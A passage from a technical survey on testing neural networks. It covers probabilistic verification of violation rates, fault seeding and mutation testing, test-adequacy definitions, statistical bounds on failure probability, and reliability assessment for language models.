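4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count.
5. Double the count once for every cut, then divide by 2^β, where β is a safety margin that the tester sets. Divide by the number of inputs in the original region to get a rate.
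6. Do all this t times and keep the lowest estimate.

Doubling gives the right count on average even if the cuts are uneven. Suppose a cut puts 600 of the 833 failing inputs on one side and 233 on the other. The estimate is then 1,200 or 466 with equal probability, which average 833.

After the division in step 5, the average estimate is the true rate divided by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 2^β times its average with a probability of at most 1/2^β, so a single estimate is too high with at most that probability. The lowest of t estimates is too high only if all of them are, which has a probability of at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives a bound of 1/128, or about 0.8%.

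Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives a lower bound on their share, and therefore an upper bound on the violation rate. The paper reports 99% confidence in the resulting interval. Since either bound can be wrong, the guaranteed confidence is strictly only about 98.4%, though the difference is small in practice.

A larger margin needs fewer repetitions but gives a wider interval. For a network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, three settings with nearly the same guarantee gave:

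| β | t | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 32 seconds |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 8 minutes |
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |

### Results on aircraft networks

The most realistic test used ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft and a standard benchmark for verifiers. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One property requires that when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower than one's own, the score for "clear of conflict" is never the highest of the five outputs. According to Marzari and colleagues, 34 of the networks violate this property.

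CountingProVe took about four hours per network and gave intervals 2.8 percentage points wide on average. For one network, the violation rate was between 2.35% and 5.22%. The exact algorithm did not finish within 24 hours on any of the ACAS Xu networks in the comparison.

The paper converts the lower bound of 2.35% into at least 23,547 violating inputs at three decimal places. That is 2.35% of 1,001 × 1,001, the size of a grid for two input variables. With five variables, the true count is probably far higher, which makes the total less useful for measuring progress, because a tester who had found 100 violations would have found almost 0% of them. The violation rate is more useful here as the probability that a random input from the region breaks the property.

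For that purpose, plain random sampling would have done better. Running the network and comparing five scores is enough to check this property, so no one has to label the inputs by hand. If the true rate is about 4%, a million random inputs give a 99% interval only 0.1 percentage points wide, and running them through such a small network takes little time. CountingProVe used samples of three million inputs just to place its cuts. The total is therefore accessible largely because the property is written down, which removes the need for a human oracle, rather than because of the counting algorithm.

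Proof is more valuable when violations are very rare or absent. On a second property, which all 45 networks satisfy, CountingProVe gave upper bounds of 2.26% to 2.88% for the five networks reported, although the true violation rate was zero. On the first property, an ordinary verifier proved in 74 seconds that one network had no violations. CountingProVe took 245 minutes on the same network and showed only that the rate was at most 2.54%.

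Sampling also tends to miss rare violations. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of networks to move a robot or a simulated agent to a goal. They found that unsafe inputs can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to hit, and that even a few such inputs can greatly affect safety.

### Faster methods and the size of the networks

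Later methods are much faster. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate. The lower bound is the share of inputs already proved to be violations, and the upper bound is 100% minus the share already proved safe. The first proof about the braking network showed that a quarter of the inputs were safe, so the upper bound would then be 75%. Further cuts would bring both bounds towards 8.2%. These bounds are certain, unlike the intervals from CountingProVe, and the user can stop the algorithm once they are close enough together.

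The violation rate weights every input in the region equally, so it can differ greatly from the failure rate in use if drivers or pilots rarely meet the unsafe situations. The method also accepts any other probability distribution over the inputs. On a robustness question about ACAS Xu, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier method.

Other researchers try to describe the region where a property holds as a set of boxes, which shows where the unsafe inputs are as well as how many. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) introduced ε-ProVe, which allows a small share of errors inside the boxes. *PREMAP* (2024) uses approximations that allow none, and the paper describes the method as scaling to both low- and high-dimensional problems.

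*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, late 2025) presents a method called RF-ProVe. It trains many small decision trees on 20,000 random inputs and takes from each tree the boxes in which every input had the wanted output. It checks any box that contains too few of these inputs by drawing about 1,380 new ones. If less than 99.5% of the box had the wanted output, the chance that all the new inputs would have it is below 0.1%. In the paper's evaluation, RF-ProVe was faster than PREMAP on all four tasks and faster than ε-ProVe on two.

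On the hardest of their four tasks, an aerospace control problem called DubinsRejoin, the aim was to cover 90% of the target region:

| Method | Boxes | Share of region covered | Errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

An exact method took over 6,300 seconds on the easiest task, and the researchers left it out of the other three because those networks were too large for it.

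These networks are all small controllers that take a few numbers as input. ACAS Xu has 300 hidden neurons per network, while Pei and colleagues counted 94,059 neurons in the image classifier ResNet50. The RF-ProVe experiments included no image datasets. Marzari and colleagues argue that boxes of pixel values are hard to interpret, and that the older methods already struggle with DubinsRejoin.

### Why "this image is misclassified" is not a property

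The inputs of ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so "far away and much slower" can be written as limits on distance and speed. Nobody has such a formula for "the image shows a 7", so faster algorithms would not be enough to count the unsafe inputs of image networks. A second network could decide which images show a 7, but its mistakes would affect the count.

The usual substitute is a property about one reference image. Corsi and colleagues describe the region as a small neighbourhood around the reference input, and a violation as any input there that gets a different answer. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), which studies language models, connects this violation rate to the network's probabilistic local robustness, which equals one minus the rate.

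Local robustness measures whether a network's answers change near a reference input, so it can miss answers that are consistently wrong. For example, the violation rate is 0% close to speed 0.5 and gap 0.9, where the braking network wrongly fails to brake. A tester can fix this by writing the correct label into the property, but this requires a label for each reference image, and the count still covers only inputs very close to those images.

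### Estimating native faults from planted ones

Fault seeding, an idea usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM in the early 1970s, needs no formula for the mistake. Suppose a colleague plants 50 faults in a program without telling the tester where they are. The tests find 40 of the planted faults and 60 native ones, meaning faults that were there already. The tests found 80% of the planted faults, so if they also found 80% of the native faults, the total number of native faults is

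60 / 0.8 = 75

and about 15 remain. Chance alone makes this imprecise. With only 50 planted faults, the plausible range for the native total is roughly 65 to 90.

The larger uncertainty comes from the assumption that planted and native faults are equally easy to find. If native faults are harder to find, the same test results imply a different total:

| Chance of finding a native fault, compared with a planted one | Share of native faults found | Native faults in total |
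|---|---|---|
| the same | 80% | 75 |
| half | 40% | 150 |
| one tenth | 8% | 750 |

The tester cannot use the counts of 40 and 60 to tell these cases apart. The assumption is especially doubtful for the native faults that remain after long testing, which matter most here, because they are probably hard to find.

Seeding faults is also awkward in a neural network. If a developer plants mistakes in the training data and retrains, all the weights change, and the native faults change with them. Several planted changes in one network may mask or amplify each other. Researchers therefore usually make many copies of the network, plant one fault in each, and compare each copy with the original.

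### Mutants of a neural network

These copies are called mutants, and a test set kills a mutant if it reveals the planted fault. In the simplest definition, one input that the original network gets right and the mutant gets wrong is enough. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the test set kills. The total number of mutants is known because the tester made them.

Take three mutants of the braking network, with the earlier tests A (speed 0.8, gap 0.4), B (0.2, 0.9) and C (0.5, 0.9):

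- The first mutant computes h2 − h1 instead of h1 − h2. It fails to brake on test A, so the tests kill it.
- The second computes h1 from 1 × speed instead of 2 × speed. It gives the same answers as the original on all three tests, so it survives. A test with speed 0.5 and gap 0.6 would kill it.
- The third sets h2's weight in the final neuron to 0. This happens to repair the network, so no test can kill the mutant.

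The mutation score is 1/3, or 1/2 if the tester notices that the third mutant is unkillable and removes it. An unkillable mutant is an infeasible goal, like a branch that no input can reach.

There are two main ways to make mutants. Source-level mutation changes the training program or data and then trains a new network. DeepCrime, the main tool of this kind, can make 24 types of change based on studies of real faults, such as mislabelling data, removing data or lowering the learning rate. Model-level mutation changes a network after training, for example by shuffling some weights, blocking a neuron or duplicating a layer. DeepMutation++ can make eight types of model-level change to networks without feedback loops.

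Model-level mutants take much less time. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) compared the two tools on LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network. The analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and over 123 hours with DeepCrime.

Training involves chance, so two networks trained from the same unaltered program will disagree on some images. In source-level mutation, a single disagreement between the original and a mutant may therefore have nothing to do with the planted fault. DeepCrime trains both versions many times and uses a statistical test to decide whether the test set distinguishes the two groups. One can also give each input a killing probability, which is 0.6 if the input exposes the mutant in three of five pairs of trained networks.

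Even with the same mutants and tests, the score depends on the formula. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, which the original network reads correctly. One mutant misreads the first two images and another misreads all four. Three published formulas then give:

| What the formula counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants killed by at least one image | 2 / 2 | 100% |
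| Digits on which each mutant fails, out of ten digits per mutant | (2 + 3) / 20 | 25% |
| Average share of mutants that each image kills | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 | 75% |

### TEASMA: from a score to a share of faults

None of these percentages is the share of native faults found, but it may be possible to convert one into the other. TEASMA learns the conversion separately for each network, using the training data, which already have labels:

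1. Run the network on its training images, collect those it misclassifies and sort them into clusters with the method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues. Each cluster counts as one fault.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training images, 300 of each size. For each subset, calculate an adequacy score, such as the mutation score, and the share of the clusters that it hits. Vary the size until these shares run from below 5% to above 95%.
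3. Fit a curve that predicts the share of clusters from the score.
4. Calculate the same score for a new, unlabelled test set and read the predicted share off the curve, with a 95% prediction interval. If the share is high enough, pay people to label the test set.

Step 4 needs no labels, because a mutant counts as killed if its answer differs from the original network's.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried this on eight combinations of networks and image collections, including ImageNet, with model-level mutants and three coverage metrics. The mutation score that counts digits, or classes in general, gave the best predictions. They were typically off from the actual share by 9 percentage points, averaged over the eight combinations, compared with 17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 18 for input distribution coverage. Density-based surprise coverage did badly, and for two networks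 the actual share was about eight times the predicted one. The mutation score took about five times as long to apply as distance-based surprise coverage.

The fitted curves differ greatly between networks, which is direct evidence against the seeding assumption. A mutation score of 80% corresponded to 80% of the fault clusters for a network that classifies clothes, but to only 20% for one that reads house numbers. If a tester had killed 80% of the mutants and found 60 clusters, the seeding formula would give a total of 75. That would be correct for the first network, but the second would have 300.

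The close fit between score and share may partly reflect subset size, since a larger subset tends to kill more mutants and hit more clusters even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Predicting the share from size alone would show how much the mutation score adds, but size was not among the four predictors the researchers compared.

A more basic limit is that TEASMA's total includes only faults already observed, because its clusters contain only failures on training images. When Abbasishahkoo and colleagues checked their predictions, they assigned every misclassified test image to the nearest existing cluster, so a new kind of failure could not appear as a new fault. They also left out clusters that no image in the full test set hit, so that a test set could reach 100%. A predicted share of 90% therefore means 90% of the known clusters that the available images can expose. TEASMA has no term,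 like the missing mass, to account for unseen kinds of failure.

The number of known clusters can also vary widely between studies of the same architecture. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found 307 clusters for a LeNet-5 trained on handwritten digits, which misclassified about 4% of 60,000 training images, or 2,400. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had found 85 clusters for another LeNet-5 that misclassified 8,055 training images. The network with fewer failures had more than three times as many "faults", though the totals need not agree because the two teams trained their networks and chose their clustering settings separately.

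TEASMA also relies on the test images resembling the training images. If a network trained on sunny streets is used in snow, the curve gives little information about the share of its snow-related faults that the tests have found.

### How closely mutants resemble real faults

TEASMA can work with unrealistic mutants as long as their relationship with the fault clusters is predictable. Realism matters more when researchers use mutants in place of real faults, as Kim and colleagues did when they compared test sets to challenge the coverage score NLC. In December 2025, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* became the first study to directly compare source-level and model-level mutants with real faults. It used 86 real faults, each with a repaired version, from four public collections.

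The researchers made mutants from the repaired version with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. They represented the real fault, the repaired version and each mutant by five networks apiece, and calculated every test input's killing probability for the mutant and for the real fault. From these they computed two measures:

coupling = (sum of the smaller probability for each input) / (sum of the mutant's probabilities)

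similarity = (sum of the smaller probability for each input) / (sum of the larger probability for each input)

Suppose three inputs kill a mutant with probabilities 1, 0.6 and 0, and expose the real fault with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Taking the smaller probability for each input gives a sum of 1, and taking the larger gives 2.4. The mutant's probabilities add up to 1.6. Coupling is then 1/1.6, or 0.63, and similarity is 1/2.4, or 0.42. Coupling is high if inputs that kill the mutant also expose the real fault. Similarity is high only if inputs that expose the real fault also kill the mutant.

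Source-level mutants were more realistic on both measures. They had the highest or joint-highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, and the highest or joint-highest median similarity for 64. Both differences were statistically significant and remained when the researchers reran DeepMutation++ with stronger changes. The advantage was smaller for faults in the training data than for faults in the training program.

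But even source-level mutants were not close copies of real faults. For the best types of source-level change, typical coupling was about 0.6 and typical similarity about 0.25. For model-level changes, the best figures were about 0.5 and just under 0.2. One reason may be that each mutant contains a single planted change, while many of the real faults combined several mistakes.

Low similarity alone does not refute the seeding assumption, because two faults can be equally easy to find through different inputs. Coupling and similarity together give a better comparison of how easy the faults are to find. If a mutant had a coupling of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.25, the real fault's killing probabilities would add up to twice the mutant's, so a random test would be about twice as likely to expose the real fault. Planting such mutants would make the seeding formula overestimate the number of native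 faults.

For faults that nobody has found, a seeding estimate based on DeepCrime's mutants is more likely to be too low. The 86 real faults are ones that developers noticed, and the researchers kept only those with an observable effect on the network's behaviour. DeepCrime discards mutants that are too easy to kill, but faults that have escaped all testing so far may still be much harder to expose than either group.

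## What researchers mean by an adequate test set

Planting faults helps testers who call a test set adequate once it has found nearly all of a network's faults. Other researchers define adequacy differently, so they would accept different solutions to the open problem:

| An adequate test set | What would solve the problem |
|---|---|
| finds nearly all faults | a reliable estimate of the total number of faults |
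| meets every goal on a finite list | a list whose completion leaves few serious faults |
| has a high predicted rate of fault detection | a score that predicts this rate for new networks and data |
| represents the inputs of real use | a way to sample those inputs at random |
| shows that failures are rare enough | a trustworthy upper limit on the probability of failure |

### Finding nearly all faults

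Huang and colleagues designed Themis with this aim, which the tester with 100 faults shares. The main objection is that some faults matter far more than others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data on large conventional systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Finding and repairing all of these would raise the share of faults found by about 33 percentage points, but users would hardly notice.

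Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Yuan and colleagues found that test generators produce an overwhelming number of failing inputs from a limited set of transformations. Yuan's team proposed looking for the transformations that cause errors, such as rotating the image, instead of collecting individual inputs.

### Completing a finite list of goals

Kim and colleagues take this view when they ask for a score with a known maximum. They start from Ammann and Offutt's textbook definition of a criterion as a rule or collection of rules that impose specific requirements on a test set. If the list of requirements is finite, an outsider can check that the tests meet all of them, but this is reassuring only if the requirements are related to faults.

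Such goals are hard to design. Guo and colleagues summarise experiments from 2024 in which Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size. When the sets contained different proportions of adversarial examples, surprise coverage rose with the number of errors exposed, but metrics based on neuron outputs did not. When the sets contained different numbers of classes, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of classes, while surprise coverage hardly changed. A developer who wants tests that are both varied and good at exposing errors could therefore find that these metrics rank the same test sets differently.

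Guo and colleagues suggest defining the goals from the purpose of testing, for example as regions of the input space where the network has low confidence. These goals might track errors better, but someone would still have to decide where each region ends. Goals based on low confidence would also miss the errors that a network makes with high confidence.

### Predicting fault detection

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues built TEASMA for engineers who need to know whether to trust a network's good results on a test set. An accuracy of 99% means little if the tests would have missed most faults. The main objection is still that TEASMA's predictions rely on failures that somebody has already observed.

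Detecting faults is only one reason for testing. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compared 15 metrics for choosing test inputs across 13 models. It evaluated the metrics separately on detecting faults, estimating a model's performance and choosing data for retraining, because many earlier studies had looked only at fault detection.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a network gets 20 of 1,000 images wrong and the tester can label only 50. The 50 images on which the network is least confident might include 15 of the failures. That sample is excellent for finding faults, but its error rate is 30%, while the network's true rate is 2%. A random sample of 50 would contain one failure on average, so its error rate would be right on average, but about 19 failures would remain undiscovered.

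### Representing real use

Li and colleagues' operational testing aims to accurately estimate a network's error rate in the setting where people will use it. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos argue that this requires a random sample of the images the network will process there, and that testers can rarely get one.

They give an example where random sampling may be possible. A hospital could collect every X-ray it takes in a year and treat the collection as a random sample of its X-rays, provided that the X-rays don't change much from year to year. Applying the result to another hospital also requires assuming that its X-rays are similar.

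Most image collections start from a list of classes, often with a target number of images for each. People then find the images with search engines or photograph them themselves. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. A quota sets how many stop signs are in the collection, but not how many of them appear at dusk.

Suppose a network misreads 1% of road signs in daylight and 20% at dusk, and that 20% of real driving takes place at dusk. Its error rate in use is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. If only 5% of the test photographs show dusk, the measured error rate will be about 1.95%. Adding more photographs with the same mix would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 4.8%. With a million photographs, the usual 95% interval would extend only about 0.03 percentage points either side of 1.95%.

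Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics to show how large such errors can get. For n test images from a population of N possible images,

mean squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the network gets it right, and σ² is the variance of the network's correctness, which is at most 1/4. In a random sample, E[ρ²] is 1/(N − 1), so the error shrinks as n grows. In a non-random sample of less than half the population, E[ρ²] can be as large as n/(N − n). The n then cancels out, so the mean squared error can be almost σ² however many images the tester collects. That is a typical error of up to 50 percentage points.

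In Goldman and Tsotsos's example, the test set contains half of all possible images and E[ρ²] is 0.01. The typical error is then at most 5 percentage points, the same as for 100 random images. They conclude that a tester who wants to be within 5 points must sample at least half the population, or 5 × 10^19 images if there are 10^20. This conclusion is too strong, because the correlation can't stay that high in a small sample. By their own limit, E[ρ²] is at most about 10^-11 for a billion images out of 10^20. The dusk example also contradicts it, since the error is 2.85 points even though the test set contains a tiny fraction of all possible photographs.

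Goldman and Tsotsos argue more convincingly that nobody can work out ρ from the test set alone. The tester who measured an error rate of 1.95% cannot tell from the photographs whether the true rate is 2% or 20%. Non-random samples can also be very poor in practice. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of 10.

A tester can correct a known imbalance by weighting the results. If 20% of driving takes place at dusk, weighting the two error rates accordingly gives the 4.8%. This works if the dusk photographs in the test set resemble dusk in real use, but it doesn't help with conditions missing from the test set, such as snow. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend judging how a network reaches its decisions instead, for example whether it recognises ships by their shape or by the water around them. That may reveal a bad shortcut, but it doesn't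 provide an error rate.

### Bounding the probability of failure

If testers can sample from real use, they can limit the probability of failure without knowing how many faults the network has. Suppose each test is an independent random draw from the operational distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If the network fails on a random input with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is

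(1 − p)^n

After n tests without a failure, the tester looks for the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The tester can then state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3/n. This confidence level means that if the true probability were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of test runs of this length would be free of failures. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

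The calculation doesn't use the number of faults, so a network with one fault gets the same bound as a network with a million if they fail equally often. The bound also covers every kind of failure, whereas the Good-Turing estimate covers only kinds that testers haven't yet seen.

Testers can still bound the failure probability when some tests fail. The bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. If the tester's 100 faults came from 100 failures in 10,000 random tests, the failure probability is at most about 1.2%, even though the total number of faults is unknown.

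Very low failure probabilities require enormous numbers of tests. The last column shows how long it would take people to label the images at five seconds each:

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 42 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 2 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 2,000 working years |

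The labels must also be reliable. If the labellers make the same mistakes as the network on half of its failures, those failures will look like correct answers. The 3/n limit then applies only to the rate of the other failures, so the limit on the total failure rate is 6/n.

The tests must also be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 3 million frames in 28 hours, but these amount to far fewer than 3 million independent tests and may not include any snow or fog.

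Finally, the bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the tests. If all of a network's failures occur at dusk, and dusk is four times as common in use as in the tests, the bound on the failure probability in use is 12/n.

### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much reliability anyone could demonstrate for complex software. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

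They assumed that the software fails at a constant rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about what the rate is. After t0 hours of testing without a failure, the probability that the software runs for another t hours without one is

t0 / (t0 + t)

After t0 hours of testing without a failure, the software therefore has an even chance of running for another t0 hours without one. To show an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would need to run it for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

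Someone who starts with a favourable opinion needs less testing, but the opinion then does most of the work. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a tester with only 1,000 hours available, who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, must essentially believe in the million from the start. They considered several kinds of evidence that might justify such a belief:

- **The developers' record.** If a method of development has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system misses its target.
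- **Finding and repairing faults.** In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units as developers repaired faults. The total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, so it took nearly 12 times as much testing to make the system less than four times as reliable. Testing tends to expose the frequent faults first, and each later repair brings a smaller improvement. A repair can also introduce a new fault.
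- **Several versions of the same system.** If two versions failed independently, they would seldom fail together. But inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other.

The dusk example shows the problem with relying on several versions. Suppose 80% of signs are seen in daylight and 20% at dusk, and two networks each fail on 1% of the daylight signs and 20% of the dusk signs, independently within each condition. Both fail on the same sign in 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.81% of cases. Someone who knew only that each network's overall error rate was 4.8%, and assumed their failures were independent overall, would calculate 0.23%.

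Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the obstacle is a lack of evidence, which better statistics can't make up for. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, engineers were never to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. Testers can check this figure with 30,000 failure-free demands.

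How often a system has to work therefore makes a large difference. Goldman and Tsotsos list the limits in an international safety standard, IEC 61508. At its strictest level, a part that works only occasionally may fail once in 10,000 uses, and a part in continuous operation may fail once in 100 million hours. Demonstrating the continuous limit at 95% confidence requires 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at this level, but that its guidance also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

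### Recent work on networks and language models

Some researchers avoid the problem of sampling from real use by asking a narrower question. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, estimate how likely a network is to fail when someone perturbs its inputs, and use exact statistical tests to attach a guarantee to the estimate. A tester can easily generate as many perturbed inputs as needed, but the guarantee doesn't cover how often the network fails on new roads or in unfamiliar weather.

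*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) emphasises that even the operational distribution differs between users of a language model. Suppose a model gets 1% of programming questions and 10% of legal questions wrong. A user who asks nine programming questions for every legal question will get wrong answers 1.9% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix will get them 9.1% of the time. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure, so a single reliability figure for the model would be misleading. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini noted a similar problem with operating systems, whose reliability differed greatly between sites.

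Language models also complicate the assumption that tests are independent. Later answers in a conversation depend on earlier ones, so ten answers from one conversation are not ten independent tests.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) presents a method for assessing the reliability of workflows in which several language models cooperate. The assessor divides the possible tasks into groups of similar difficulty and estimates each model's failure probability in each group. The assessor then combines these estimates according to how the workflow uses the models, for example whether one failure spoils the result or another model can correct it. Finally, the assessor averages over the groups, using a range for how common each one is. This use of ranges, called imprecise probability, also appears in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*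 (2025).

The range comes from a standard statistical model. If a log of past use contains M tasks, of which m belong to a certain group, the estimated share of that group lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s sets how cautious the estimate is. With s = 2 and a log of 100 tasks, a group that never appeared could still make up 2/102, or about 2%, of future use. If the models always failed on that group, the workflow could fail 2% of the time despite a perfect record on every logged task. The method therefore makes some allowance for unfamiliar tasks, though its size depends on the choice of s.

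Rare behaviour matters more when a model has many users. If a model answers 100 million requests a day, a harmful response with a probability of one in a million occurs about 100 times a day. Testing 10,000 random requests without finding a harmful response shows only that the probability is at most 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 30,000 harmful responses a day. To forecast rarer behaviour from so few requests, researchers have to assume something about how the chance of a harmful response varies between requests. Near misses might help, but only if they have the same causes as the harmful responses.

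### Rare faults and severe faults

A failure probability can rank repairs very differently from a count of faults. Suppose a network that reads road signs has these faults:

| Type of fault | Number | Failure probability from each | Combined failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | 1 in 1,000 images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 1 in a billion images | 1 in a million |

Fixing all 1,000 rare faults removes 99.9% of the faults but lowers the failure probability only from 0.1001% to 0.1%. Fixing only the common fault, which is 0.1% of the faults, lowers the failure probability to 0.0001%.

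The failure probability alone may still be a poor guide to which fault to repair. Suppose the common fault makes the car misread parking signs, at an average cost of $1, and one of the rare faults makes it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign and crash, at a cost of $10 million. Over a billion images, the parking fault causes a million failures that cost $1 million in total, while the stop-sign fault causes one failure on average, which costs $10 million. Three million random tests would have a 0.3% chance of exposing the stop-sign fault.

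A low average error rate can also hide a group of people for whom the network never works. Goldman and Tsotsos imagine a network with an error rate of 1% in a setting that tolerates 5%. If 1% of the population belongs to a certain group, the network could fail on every member of that group and on nobody else. A tester can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each group. Showing that this group's error rate is below 5% takes 60 failure-free tests on its members, and a random sample would need about 6,000 people to include that many.

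Separate limits for each kind of harm are harder to establish because severe failures may be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety-critical functions in simple, separate parts of a system and analysing the design specifically for dangerous failures. In the example, this might mean adding an independent way to detect stop signs, such as a map of their locations.

### Open problems in research and practice

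Guo and colleagues end their 2025 survey with seven open problems for coverage-guided testing:

1. Coverage metrics have a weak connection with what testers care about, such as errors, robustness and fairness.
2. Researchers have designed most metrics for older types of network, and have done little for language models and image generators.
3. Most studies concern images, with much less work on text, speech, program code and other data.
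4. Recording the activity inside a large network takes a lot of computing time and memory.
5. Researchers have paid little attention to how training data and settings affect their results.
6. Studies use different datasets and measures, which makes them hard to compare.
7. The available tools depend on different software frameworks.

Guo and colleagues attribute the weak connection in the first item on the list to metrics that describe low-level network activity and miss the properties that matter to testers. The list does not include the unknown total of fault-inducing behaviours.

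Developers' complaints only partly overlap with the list. *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 developers from various industries about testing systems that keep changing. The difficulties they reported include collecting test data, differences between a system's behaviour in offline tests and in live use, and regression faults, where an update breaks something that used to work. All three make a failure probability hard to establish. The tester needs data that represent live use, and after each update, a clean run on the old version no longer bounds the new version's failure probability.

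In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) cite the same interviews as evidence that developers find adequacy metrics hard to choose and use. Some metrics have no public code, and others depend on broken software or are complicated to install. ADEPT puts 11 metrics in one program: five based on neuron activity, two versions of surprise, input distribution coverage, a metric for the boundaries between classes, and two mutation scores. The user supplies a network and a test set, picks a metric, and gets a score with a record of the settings and computing time.

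Kao and colleagues set out to make existing metrics easier to run and compare, and they don't recommend one over the others. Their paper contains no experiment on which metric best predicts faults. Any ranking would also depend on the purpose of testing, since a metric that picks out failing inputs may give a poor estimate of the error rate.

Researchers have not settled on a formula for the mutation score. ADEPT reports the plain share of mutants killed, not the class-based score that predicted best in TEASMA. A developer who wanted to predict the share of faults from ADEPT's score would have to fit a new curve and check its accuracy.
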